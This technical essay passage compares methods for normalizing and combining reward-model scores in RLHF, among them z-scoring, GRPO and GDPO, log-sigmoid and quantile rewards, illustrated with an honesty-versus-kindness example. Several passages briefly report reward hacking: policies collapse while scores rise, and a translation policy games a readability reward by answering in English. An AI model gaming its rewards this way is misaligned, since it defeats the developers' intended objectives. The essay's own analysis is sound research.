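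Some reinforcement learning algorithms remove the shift while training the policy. One of them, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts from each reward the average reward of the others, as Lambert explains. C(x) appears in both quantities, so it cancels exactly, while the unit stays the same. With a weighted sum of rewards, RLOO therefore needs no separate rule for the zero, but it doesn't settle the exchange rate between the rewards.

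### Recipes that also set the unit

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* that most open-source implementations of PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used with reward models, z-score the rewards. During policy training, the code subtracts a mean from each new score and divides the result by a standard deviation, both computed on a calibration set such as the reward model's training data. Yin and colleagues say this centres the rewards, reduces their variance and stabilizes PPO.

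With one reward model, z-scoring changes how heavily PPO penalizes drift from the starting policy relative to the reward. PPO subtracts the KL penalty after the normalization, so it maximizes r/σ − β · KL, where σ is the standard deviation of the raw scores. This is equivalent to maximizing r − βσ · KL. If σ is 3, a β of 0.01 acts like a β of 0.03 on the raw scores. Z-scoring lets a developer reuse a value of β for reward models with different scales.

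With two reward models, z-scoring is variance normalization, with the calibration set as the option set. Z-scoring sets one exchange rate for all prompts, which is the broad form of the rule. But a standard deviation computed across prompts also depends on C(x), because the total variance is the average variance within prompts plus the variance of the prompts' means. Suppose the calibration set contains two prompts, both with the same honesty and kindness gaps as the short story example.

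| Honesty scores on prompt 1 | Honesty scores on prompt 2 | Standard deviation | Implied k | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.82 | 1.73 | A |
| 2, 1, 0 | 4, 3, 2 | 1.29 | 2.74 | C |

The two honesty models make the same predictions about every comparison within a prompt, but after z-scoring, the blunt truth wins with one and the comforting falsehood with the other. Subtracting the overall mean does not help, because it leaves the two-point difference between the prompts. A developer can avoid the problem by first subtracting each prompt's mean and then computing one standard deviation from all the resulting values. Unlike z-scoring each prompt separately, this keeps a single exchange rate across prompts.

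Yin and colleagues encountered a related problem within responses. Their reward model scores short segments of a response, and the policy receives the sum. Opening segments are often greetings, which say little and tend to score low. Normalizing all segments with the same mean and standard deviation made the rewards for greetings clearly negative, which discouraged the policy from producing them. The resulting model, which Yin and colleagues call an "impolite LM", did worse on benchmarks. They instead made the mean and standard deviation depend on a segment's position in the response, estimating both by regression on 60,000 sampled data points.

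This failure occurred because the policy could avoid a low-scoring segment by leaving it out. When each response gets one score, a low constant for a prompt does not have this effect, because the policy cannot choose its prompts.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) normalizes each reward model's scores with a fixed mean and standard deviation, computed before training from the initial model's responses to all the training prompts. The stated purpose is to keep rewards comparable across reward models for analysis. The experiments train each policy on one reward model at a time, but a developer could use the same procedure to combine several. The starting policy would then determine how much each option counts toward the mean and standard deviation. The recipe also subtracts the average reward of the four responses sampled for each prompt, which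 removes C(x) from the training signal but not from the standard deviation computed beforehand.

The loss used to train a reward model can set the unit too. Hong and colleagues tested a hinge loss, max(0, m − (r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))), which stops pushing two scores apart once their gap reaches m. Even if raters are unanimous that C is kinder than A, this loss doesn't push k above m. The unit then depends on m, which the developer chooses. They also tried dividing each gap by √(r(x, y⁺)² + r(x, y⁻)²). Doubling all the scores doesn't change this ratio, so the comparisons no longer determine the scale. This version underperformed in every test of generalization.

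### When the policy moves away from the calibration data

Statistics computed before training describe the responses that the developer scored at that time, and training changes the responses. Eisenstein and colleagues show how much reward models' scores can differ as a result. They used one of their 25 similarly accurate models to select the best of several responses, then scored that response with the others. Models with a different pretraining seed gave it much lower scores than the model used to select it, and this gap persisted in larger models.

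Some gap is expected, because selecting the response a model scores highest favours responses it overrates. But models that shared the selecting model's pretraining seed scored the selected responses higher than the other models did, which suggests they shared some of its errors. Reinforcement learning also made the models' rankings of the policy's responses diverge, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

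Two models can therefore have the same mean on the calibration data but different means on the responses the policy later produces. These experiments compared average scores and rankings, so they are weaker evidence about changes in standard deviations. But a standard deviation can easily change when the policy does. Suppose honesty and kindness scores both start with a standard deviation of 1, and training makes nearly every response warm, so the standard deviation for kindness falls to 0.2 while the one for honesty stays at 1. If the developer keeps the old statistics, the exchange rate stays constant, but kindness has less influence on which responses the policy learns to prefer. If the developer recomputes them, the two standard deviations are equal again, but each remaining difference in kindness counts five times as much as before.

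The philosophical case for broad variance normalization favours keeping the old statistics, since it relies on fixed option weights and a constant exchange rate. Keeping them doesn't help if the reward models have become inaccurate on the new responses, because a one-point gap may then be an error.

### Recipes for several rewards

The simplest way to combine rewards is a weighted sum without normalization. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) writes the objective for reinforcement learning with combined rewards this way. Lambert mentions that a developer can also combine a reward model linearly with a verifiable reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the reward model is a Bradley-Terry model and the weights are equal, a correct answer adds as much to the total as the reward gap between two responses when raters prefer the better one 73%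 of the time.

Some code normalizes the total reward without balancing its parts. GRPO, a popular alternative to PPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The GRPO code from version 0.18 of TRL, reproduced in NVlabs' *DLER GDPO*, multiplies each raw reward by its weight and adds the results before normalizing. Subtracting the mean removes every reward model's C(x), but dividing the total by one number scales honesty and kindness equally, so the exchange rate between them still depends on their raw scales.

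The same code counts missing scores as zero. If a kindness model scores only some of the responses in a group, its zero point can determine which response wins, even under a weighted sum. *GDPO* proposes normalizing each reward separately, and says in its abstract that recent work had defaulted to GRPO for multiple rewards without examining whether it was suitable.

Other recipes z-score the rewards before adding them. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this for three rewards, using each one's mean and standard deviation in the current batch. This is meant to make training more stable by keeping any reward from dominating because of its scale. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), also on image generation, combines a Bradley-Terry preference reward with a checklist scored 0 or 1. According to the paper, the reward with the highest variance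 dominates a plain weighted sum, which makes the weight extremely hard to tune.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) z-scores two auxiliary rewards in each batch so that they "contribute comparably", then gives each a weight of 0 or 0.1. It adds them to a main reward, which its formula does not normalize. The weights therefore fix how much a standard deviation of one auxiliary reward counts relative to a standard deviation of the other, but doubling the scale of the main reward would halve the influence of both relative to it.

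*Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) reviews ways to choose among generated candidates. Weighted sums usually need extensive tuning, and the weights may not suit every prompt. Min–max scaling, or range normalization over the available candidates, is sensitive to outliers such as the sneering reply D. Adding ranks avoids sensitivity to both scale and outliers but discards the size of the differences. In the short story example, if A and B share a rank for kindness, the weighted ranks are 2.22 for A and 2.04 for C, so A wins for every positive k.

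Stable training and easier tuning are good reasons to normalize, but they do not show that a standard deviation of honesty is worth as much as a standard deviation of kindness. After z-scoring, the weights of 0.48 and 0.52 apply to standard deviations computed from whatever data the developer used. The developer could then read the trained policy's responses and adjust the weights until the balance seemed right. In that case, the developer's judgment would determine the exchange rate between honesty and kindness, and z-scoring would only be a convenient starting point.

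## Calibration against reference completions: derivations and experiments

Z-scoring measures a response against the average of a dataset. Another group of methods measures it against other responses to the same prompt, called reference completions, and converts the difference in score into a probability of winning. This puts every reward model's scores on a range from 0 to 1, but does not guarantee that they share a unit.

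### A reward derived from a definition of "good"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, begin with the goal of training. Suppose each response to a prompt is either good or not. A natural target is the distribution that the starting policy would have if one kept only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, this target is

π_target(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · P(good | x, y).

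To control the strength of the push, they raise the last factor to the power 1/β. The ideal policy for a reward u is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(u(x, y)/β). The two expressions match if

u(x, y) = log P(good | x, y).

Comparison data show only which of two responses is better, so Wang and colleagues need a definition of "good". They call a response good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference completion, y_ref. Under the Bradley-Terry model the probability of this is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)), which gives

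u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the reference's score. They name this the log-sigmoid-centered transformation. The arbitrary constant C(x) appears in both scores and cancels. Models trained on labels for individual responses need no reference, so for them u is log σ(r).

The transformation reduces the reward for improving a response that is already good. Suppose raters prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores differ by 2.3, so with β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by 10. Training on the transformed scores multiplies those odds by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that if the reference is good, people would see little difference between the two responses, and that a learned reward model probably cannot tell them apart reliably.

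The slope of u shows the same effect. A small increase in the raw score raises u by 1 − P(good) times that increase, which is almost all of it for a response far below the reference, half of it for one level with the reference, and almost none of it for one far above.

### Good on every principle

With several principles, Wang and colleagues aim for responses that are good on all of them. Separate reward models give the probability of being good on each principle, but not the probability of being good on all of them at once. To get from one to the other, they assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgment on each principle is independent of the judgments on the others. The probabilities then multiply and their logarithms add:

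log P(good on all) = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂,ref) + …

Each principle can have its own reference completion.

A second example shows how this differs from adding raw scores. One response beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two principles. Another beats it 45% of the time on the first principle and 99% on the second. The odds multiply to 81 in both cases, so the raw scores have the same sum, and training on that sum does not change the relative probability of the two responses. The probabilities of being good on both principles are 0.81 and about 0.45, so the transformed reward favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8.

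The independence assumption concerns only the judgments of a single response, so it does not require helpful responses to be harmless as often as unhelpful ones. It could still fail, for example if raters who find an answer kind also tend to trust it. If 60% of raters call a response honest and 60% call it kind, independence implies that 36% call it both, but the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. A developer cannot estimate this figure from datasets that each cover one principle, but could do so by asking the same raters to judge the same responses on both.

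### What the experiments tested

Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's public comparison data, about 44,000 examples for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each set to train a reward model with 220 million parameters and half to train the policy, a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For harmlessness, the references were variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting policy and aimed for the 85th percentile of the responses' scores. They estimated this percentile by assuming that each prompt's scores were normally distributed and using two more models to predict the mean and standard deviation.

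When each principle was used alone, the transformed reward beat the raw one at every distance from the starting policy, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted language model. It also reduced some known ways of gaming the reward. Policies trained on raw rewards increasingly wrote answers as lists or told users to consult a professional.

To test the two principles together, Wang and colleagues used a weighted sum of raw scores as the baseline, trying weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reporting the best. A response counted as a success if it beat the starting policy's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed rewards did better than the baseline both in reinforcement learning and in selecting the best of up to 191 sampled responses. Selection leaves little room for exploiting errors in the rewards, so Wang and colleagues attribute the gain there mainly to the requirement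 that a response be good on both principles. However, the measure of success contains the same requirement. The experiment shows that the method balances the two principles better than a weighted sum does, but it cannot show how much helpfulness a gain in harmlessness is worth.

An ablation on helpfulness tested the two parts of the transformation separately. Subtracting the reference score alone changed nothing, as expected, because it only shifts the reward. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than using the raw reward. Leaving out the reference is equivalent to setting its score to 0 on every prompt, which is arbitrary because the shift C(x) is undetermined.

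Wang and colleagues add the transformed rewards without weights, because weighting them "doesn't have a clear motivation or interpretation". They say the choice of reference acts as a weight instead. If the reference for one principle is low, most responses pass it, and training concentrates on the other principle. They chose their own references based on which weights worked best for the baseline. Equal weights worked best for selecting among samples, so they used the median score as the reference for both principles. In reinforcement learning, a helpfulness weight of 0.6 worked best, so they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. The exchange rate between the principles therefore came partly from a search over weights.

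This hidden weight can be strong, as the short story example shows. There, A, B and C have honesty scores of (2, 1, 0) and kindness scores of (0, 0, k). With B as the reference and k = 6, the probability of being good on both principles is 0.37 for A and 0.27 for C. Raising only the kindness reference from 0 to 0.55 puts C ahead.

### A later comparison with other transformations

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the log-sigmoid rule against several alternatives. Their own proposal drops the logarithm and averages σ(r − r_ref) over several reference completions, which gives the average probability of beating a reference. They trained a model with about two billion parameters on general preference data, using a weak KL penalty, and compared each resulting model with the starting model on a standard set of instructions. The win rates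 below are corrected for length, and 50% means no improvement.

| Reward used in training | Win rate after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| Average probability of beating a reference | 70.8% |
| Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid-centered | 47.6% |
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Z-score with running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |

The raw reward and the z-score both led to collapse: the reward model's scores kept rising while the responses became much worse. The log-sigmoid rule avoided most of this damage but did not improve on the starting model. One possible reason is that log σ has no lower bound, and Fu and colleagues argue that a training reward should be bounded. The methods also used different references, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

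They acknowledge that their method barely improves the best checkpoint of a training run. It mainly gives a developer more time to stop training before the policy deteriorates. Each of these tests used a single reward model, so they are evidence about stability, not about how to combine principles.

### Average win probability as a common scale for users

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use average win probability to make different users comparable. Their reward model infers a short numerical description of a user, z, from a few of that user's choices, and then scores outcomes for that user. They found that the scores for different values of z had vastly different scales, which made it hard to train one policy for everyone. They therefore replaced the score of an outcome s with

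average over other outcomes s′ of σ(r(s, z) − r(s′, z)).

In their control experiments, Poddar and colleagues average over 1,000 comparison outcomes. They reason that these quantities are probabilities between 0 and 1, so the scaling is consistent across users.

They confuse the zero point with the scale when they explain the problem. They say that comparisons carry no information about the scale of rewards, and illustrate this with scores of 100 and 50, which fit the data as well as 50 and 0. But both pairs have a gap of 50, so the example shows only that the zero point is undetermined.

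The experiments support the method as an aid to training. In a simulated maze where users wanted the agent to reach different places, policies trained on win probabilities succeeded more often than those trained on raw scores or on scores divided by their maximum. Dividing by the mean score failed badly, which is unsurprising because the mean depends on the arbitrary zero and can be close to zero or negative. In a robot arm task, dividing by the maximum worked about as well as win probabilities.

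Poddar and colleagues also report large gains in predicting language model users' choices. On a dataset with two kinds of users, one favouring helpfulness and the other honesty, their reward model built on Llama 2 was right 76% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. These gains come from identifying the user. Converting scores to average win probabilities preserves each user's ranking, so it cannot change how accurately the model predicts choices. The language experiments did not train policies.

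Later work found problems with how the method identifies users. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that in some runs z stopped carrying information, so replacing it with random noise hardly changed the model's predictions. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that training broke down in two simulated environments, and that its own method better predicted new users' preferences. These findings do not directly concern the conversion to win probabilities.

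*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the same conversion to several reward models at once in image generation. Rewards with different ranges make it hard to balance the updates, so the paper proposes the expected win rate against the pretrained model as a common measure.

### A reference removes the shift but not the scale

Subtracting the reference's score removes any shift. But multiplying every kindness score by six also multiplies the difference from the reference by six, so the sigmoid gives a different probability.

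In the short story example, let each response's new score be its average probability of winning against all three responses, counting a comparison with itself as 0.5. With the usual weights of 0.48 for honesty and 0.52 for kindness, the totals are as follows.

| Kindness gap | A: blunt truth | B: vague answer | C: comforting falsehood | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.558 | 0.460 | 0.482 | A |
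| k = 6 | 0.512 | 0.414 | 0.575 | C |

The winner changes at a k of about 1.96, only slightly above the 1.85 for raw scores. The kindness scores run from 0.42 to 0.65 when k = 1 and from 0.33 to 0.83 when k = 6. All of them lie between 0 and 1, but the second range is more than twice as wide. More careful raters would therefore still give kindness more weight.

The log-sigmoid rule is more robust in that it limits the damage from an inflated model, but a deflated model can still lose its influence. With B as the reference and equal weights, A beats C even when k = 6, scoring −1.01 to C's −1.32. A would also win for any larger k, because the probability that C is kind enough cannot exceed 1 and C's low honesty still counts against it. But if the honesty scores shrink tenfold, to (0.2, 0.1, 0), still at k = 6, C wins by scoring −0.75 to A's −1.34. The honesty model ranks the responses as before,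 but now gives C a 48% chance of being honest enough, up from 27%. Shrinking the honesty scores by about a third is enough to change the winner at this k.

Such differences in scale occur in practice. *Swiss-Knife* (2026), which combines reward models while a language model is generating text, found that the typical spreads of its harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty scores were in a ratio of 6.4 to 4.5 to 1. With equal weights and no normalization, its theory predicts that honesty would have about 9% of the influence instead of a third. Part of the difference may be real, since the candidate responses may have differed less in honesty than in harmlessness. Whether or not it is real, a sigmoid would not correct it, because the measured spreads were all 0.005 or less and σ is almost linear over such small gaps. If a developer treated these scores as log-odds, the spreads of the win probabilities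 would have nearly the same ratio.

### Quantiles under a base policy

A quantile reward measures how often a response beats the references, but not by how much. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) defines it as the probability that a response scores higher than one drawn from the starting policy, with a tie counting as half a win, and proves that strictly increasing transformations of the raw score do not change it. The quantile reward is therefore the same whether k is 1 or 6, and however long training lasted, provided the ranking stays the same.

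They also prove that if ties never occur and the scores vary continuously, the quantile rewards of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use this fact to simplify training. The normalizing factor in the formula for the ideal policy is normally too hard to compute, because it sums over all possible responses. When the reward has an even distribution, it becomes

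Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β · (exp(1/β) − 1),

which is the same for every prompt. The policy can then learn from one scored response at a time instead of from pairs. Matrenok and colleagues add that a value of β has a comparable meaning across tasks, whatever the scale of the original reward. No reward model can multiply the starting odds between two responses by more than exp(1/β).

Both methods performed well with a single reward. Balashankar and colleagues sampled 100 references per prompt. At a given distance from the starting policy, their policies won more often than those of rival methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about as often on summarization. Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models for each algorithm they compared. On one chat dataset, their best model built on Llama 8B had a length-corrected win rate of 50.6%, against 49.2% for the next-best method. On another, the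 rates were 49.8% and 47.0%. The lead was negligible with a second base model. On programming problems, their method's average share of tests passed was 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO.

These results required surprisingly little information about the quantiles. Matrenok and colleagues used one reference per prompt on the first chat dataset and three on the second. With one reference, the estimated quantile is 1 if the response scores at least as high as the reference and 0 if it does not. Even with 100 references, the error bound that Balashankar and colleagues give implies only that, with 95% probability, every estimate for a prompt is within about 0.14 of the true quantile. An error of that size could reverse the choice between two principles whose totals are close.

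Quantiles avoid the scale problem by discarding the sizes of the gaps. If the starting policy gives A, B and C equal probability, the weighted quantile scores are 0.573 for A and 0.513 for C, for any positive k. But if the kindness model scores the vague answer 0.001 higher than the blunt truth, a difference raters could not detect, the blunt truth falls from a tie to last place on kindness. Its total drops to 0.487, and C, the falsehood, wins.

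The rule also gives every principle the same range and variance on every prompt, apart from ties. It is therefore a form of narrow normalization, so a trivial question about pancakes can count as much as a serious one. Average win probabilities reduce this problem. If the honesty scores are (0.02, 0.01, 0), the win probabilities are all close to 0.5, and honesty has little effect on the total. But this works only because win probabilities depend on the size of the score gaps, which brings back the dependence on noise.

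*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) uses a formula that connects the two approaches by averaging σ(τ · (r − r′)) over the other responses in a batch. With τ = 1 this is the average win probability, and as τ grows it approaches the rank. Multiplying τ by six has the same effect as multiplying all the scores by six, so a developer who picks a finite τ is again picking a scale. The paper uses the formula only to find the trade-offs between objectives that the policy handles worst, so that training can focus on them. The policy learns from raw rewards, and replacing the formula with min–max scaling changed the results little.

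*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a quantile method designed to keep some information about the gaps between scores. The method sorts the responses to a prompt by score, compresses the gaps between neighbours, and places the responses in proportion to the compressed gaps before mapping them to a normal distribution. It measures each gap relative to the spread of the same reward across the whole batch, so multiplying all of one model's scores by a constant has no effect. Nearly tied responses would stay close together, so the vague answer's advantage of 0.001 would hardly matter. But the method makes the gaps on each prompt sum to one, so the results still don't show how much more is at stake on one prompt than on another.

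### Who chooses the reference

A reference completion resembles a zero point that two moral theories share. For example, the two forms of utilitarianism that MacAskill and colleagues compare both assign 0 to a world without humans or animals. Such a point allows some comparisons of level, but it does not determine how much a step above zero on one theory is worth on the other. Inti's two sets of ratings for eating fish had a common unit as well as a common zero, but a reference completion supplies only the zero.

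The two zeros are also correct for different reasons, since a theory can explain why an empty world has no value, while a response becomes the zero for honesty and kindness because somebody selects it. When k = 6, the log-sigmoid rule gives these probabilities of being good on both principles.

| Reference for both principles | A: blunt truth | B: vague answer | C: comforting falsehood | Winner |
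|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.250 | 0.134 | 0.119 | A |
| B | 0.366 | 0.250 | 0.268 | A |
| C | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.250 | C |

With C as the reference, a response counts as good only if it is about as kind as a comforting falsehood, and the blunt truth is almost never that kind.

Taking the reference from the starting policy, as Wang and colleagues do for helpfulness, makes the policy's existing behavior the standard, so it may be no more neutral than picking a response by hand. If the starting policy gives comforting falsehoods more than half the time, C's scores are the medians for both honesty and kindness, and C wins. Quantile rewards also depend on the starting policy. If that policy gives the blunt truth 90% of the time and the other two responses 5% each, C wins by 0.519 to 0.511, although A wins when all three are equally common.

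*MPO* (2025) also normalizes rewards relative to a reference policy and describes normalization as particularly important for methods that maximize the lowest of several rewards.

If a person writes the reference, such as a polite refusal, others can at least read and dispute the standard it sets. A developer could go further and ask raters which response is barely acceptable on each principle. The references would then be based on the raters' judgments about honesty and kindness rather than on the starting policy. The scale of rewards above and below each reference would still depend on the noise in the raters' comparisons.

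## Experiments on normalizing each reward separately

Several research groups have trained language models on more than one reward, normalizing each reward within a small group of responses that the policy produces at the same point in training, then adding the normalized rewards together. Most of their experiments use rule-based rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests. A developer chooses the units of these rewards, whereas the unit of a preference-trained reward model depends on its raters' noise and its training. The results are therefore better evidence about stable training than about how to weigh honesty against kindness.

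### How group-based training combines rewards

GRPO z-scores the total reward within a group of responses to the same prompt. The result is each response's advantage, a number that sets how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

advantage of response j = (R_j − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

R_j is the total reward of response j, usually a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Normalizing only the total does not change the relative scales of those rewards, so the reward with the largest spread has the most influence.

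*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves this for large groups. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of about 5.1. The correlations are then 0.20 and 0.98, so the second reward almost determines what the policy learns.

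The proposed remedy, MO-GRPO, z-scores each reward within the group and adds the results. Both correlations become 0.71. Shifting one reward or multiplying it by a positive number no longer changes the ranking of the responses, so the method removes both the constant C(x) and the arbitrary scale k.

Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO by training small language models to translate English into readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, and the other was a readability score, which varied more. With a Llama model, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered translation quality from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, sometimes by answering in English. MO-GRPO raised readability to 0.69 and translation quality to 0.66. A language model that judged readability and translation quality together rated the MO-GRPO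 translations better than the starting model's 69% of the time, while it rated the GRPO translations better than the starting model's 36% of the time.

Two further tests suggest that normalizing on every prompt was not essential. In translation into Chinese, 69% of the GRPO-trained Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 6% for MO-GRPO. After Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for non-Chinese output to the readability reward, the rate fell to about 1% for both GRPO and MO-GRPO, with win rates of 71.5% and 74.0% respectively. In the other test, they normalized the rewards with a fixed mean and standard deviation from an earlier year's data. This method also prevented the policy from exploiting the readability score and performed only slightly worse than MO-GRPO.

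Ichihara and colleagues also ran one test that combined a preference-trained reward model with a reward for matching the length of a reference answer. With a Qwen model, GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider MO-GRPO's result the best because both rewards matter and the two conflict. But a developer who cared more about the reward model's score could reasonably prefer GRPO, and the test had no separate measure of overall quality. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be wrong when priorities differ, as with safety and style.

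### GDPO's experiments

GDPO, which NVIDIA researchers introduced in January 2026, also z-scores each reward within the group before summing them. It then normalizes the combined advantages across the whole batch, so that using more rewards does not make the updates larger.

The main concern was that GRPO loses information by normalizing the total reward. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored on two rewards that can be 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, it gives the same advantages, even though the better response now meets both criteria. Normalizing each reward separately and adding the results gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case.

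*GDPO* compares the two methods on tool calling, mathematics and programming, using only rule-based rewards. For tool calling, the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3 and the format reward is 0 or 1. For mathematics, one reward is 1 for a correct answer and the other is 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens.

| Task | Model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
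| Tool calling | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME | DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| AIME | DeepSeek-R1 7B | Over the length limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |

On AIME, the two models scored 29.8% and 55.4% before training, so neither method improved their accuracy. Training mainly shortened their answers, which had exceeded the length limit about 90% of the time, and GDPO reduced accuracy less than the other method did.

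It is hard to tell how much of GDPO's advantage comes from the exchange rate it sets between rewards. The NVIDIA researchers also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. This variant ranks the responses to each prompt exactly as GRPO does and changes only the size of the updates. On the tool-calling task, its accuracy was similar to GRPO's, at 29.3%, but the share of correctly formatted responses fell from 76.3% to 0%. This change affected format more than switching from GRPO to GDPO did.

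Normalizing each reward separately also did not make the weights a reliable way to control the policy's behavior. With the 7B model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the length limit, under either method. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The researchers attribute this to the policy mastering an easy objective first, almost regardless of its weight.

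Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of over-length responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changes in the weight had more predictable effects. A developer could likewise reward kindness only in responses that pass a threshold for honesty, but a Bradley-Terry honesty model does not provide a meaningful threshold.

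Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) applied the same normalization to image captioning in *BalCapRL*. Language and vision models scored each caption's correctness, coverage and writing quality on continuous scales from 0 to 1. Ye and colleagues report that the normalization again worked better than GRPO. The caption scores resemble a reward model's output more closely than pass-or-fail rewards do, but they do not come from a model fitted to comparisons, so their scale does not depend on comparison noise in the same way.

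### When a tiny difference counts as a large one

Z-scoring each reward on each prompt is narrow variance normalization, with the policy's own samples as the option set. The philosophical objection that narrow rules hide how much is at stake therefore applies to it. Suppose the policy produces four responses to a prompt, and the honesty and kindness rewards have equal weights.

| Response | Honesty | Kindness | Raw sum | Honesty z-score | Kindness z-score | Sum of z-scores |
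|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | −2 | −1.99 | 1 | −1.26 | −0.26 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | −1 | 0.63 | −0.37 |
| Third | 0.01 | −1 | −0.99 | 1 | −0.63 | 0.37 |
| Fourth | 0 | 2 | 2.00 | −1 | 1.26 | 0.26 |

The raw sum is highest for the fourth response, but the sum of z-scores is highest for the third. The third is more honest by 0.01 points and less kind by 3 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would call the third more honest 50.2% of the time and the fourth kinder 95% of the time. Z-scoring still ranks the third higher because it treats a point of honesty as worth about 316 points of kindness on this prompt. With weights of 0.48 on honesty and 0.52 on kindness, the fourth response would win, but only by 0.18 to 0.15.

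Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, derive the general rule. If one treats the normalization statistics as constants, GDPO in effect gives reward k a weight of

w_k / σ_k(x)

on prompt x, where w_k is the chosen weight and σ_k(x) is the reward's standard deviation within the group. A reward that hardly varies gets a very large weight, and one that doesn't vary at all has no effect.

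They think this may have happened in their tool-calling experiments, which included a reward for length. Among responses that earned this reward, it ranged only from 0.61 to 0.76. When all four responses to a prompt also had the correct format, the format reward did not distinguish them, and GDPO scaled the small differences in the length reward up to the size of large ones. They offer this as one of three untested explanations for why GDPO reached a lower training reward than their own method.

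Rewards of 0 or 1 limit the problem. As Olaleye and colleagues note, with four responses the standard deviation of such a reward is either 0.50 or 0.58 unless all four agree. With 16 responses that don't all agree, it lies between 0.25 and 0.52, so separate normalization can change the relative weight of two such rewards by at most a factor of about two. A reward model's scores are continuous, so their standard deviation can be arbitrarily close to zero. Experiments that mostly use pass-or-fail rewards are therefore a mild test of what would happen with honesty and kindness models.

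*LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter that limits the inflation. It trains a language model that can generate several tokens at once, with one reward for correct answers and another for speed. It z-scores the two rewards separately, but discards a prompt unless at least one response is correct and the speeds differ by a minimum amount. If every response were wrong, speed alone would decide the ranking, and the policy could learn to give wrong answers quickly. The minimum difference in speed keeps trivial differences from counting as much as large ones. This minimum is easy to choose for speed, which has a natural unit, but a minimum of 0.1 points for honesty would mean different things for two honesty models with different scales.

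Adding a constant to each standard deviation has the same drawback. Implementations already add a tiny one, such as 0.0001, to avoid dividing by zero. If they added 0.1 instead, the fourth response would beat the third by 1.14 to −0.55. But if all the honesty scores were 1,000 times larger, the same constant would barely change the normalized honesty scores, and the third response would win again, by 0.39 to 0.21.

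### How the exchange rate moves during training

The option set is a few random samples, so the exchange rate varies even when the policy stays the same. In the short story example, a second copy of the blunt truth raises the implied k to 1.91, so the comforting falsehood has the highest advantage. If the next group contains one blunt truth, one vague answer and two falsehoods, the implied k is 1.66 and the blunt truth has the highest advantage. Larger groups would reduce this randomness.

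They would not stop the exchange rate from drifting as the policy learns and the spread of a reward shrinks. For example, in a group of 16 responses with a pass-or-fail reward, a failing response has a z-score of about −1 when half the group fails and about −3.8 when it is the only failure.

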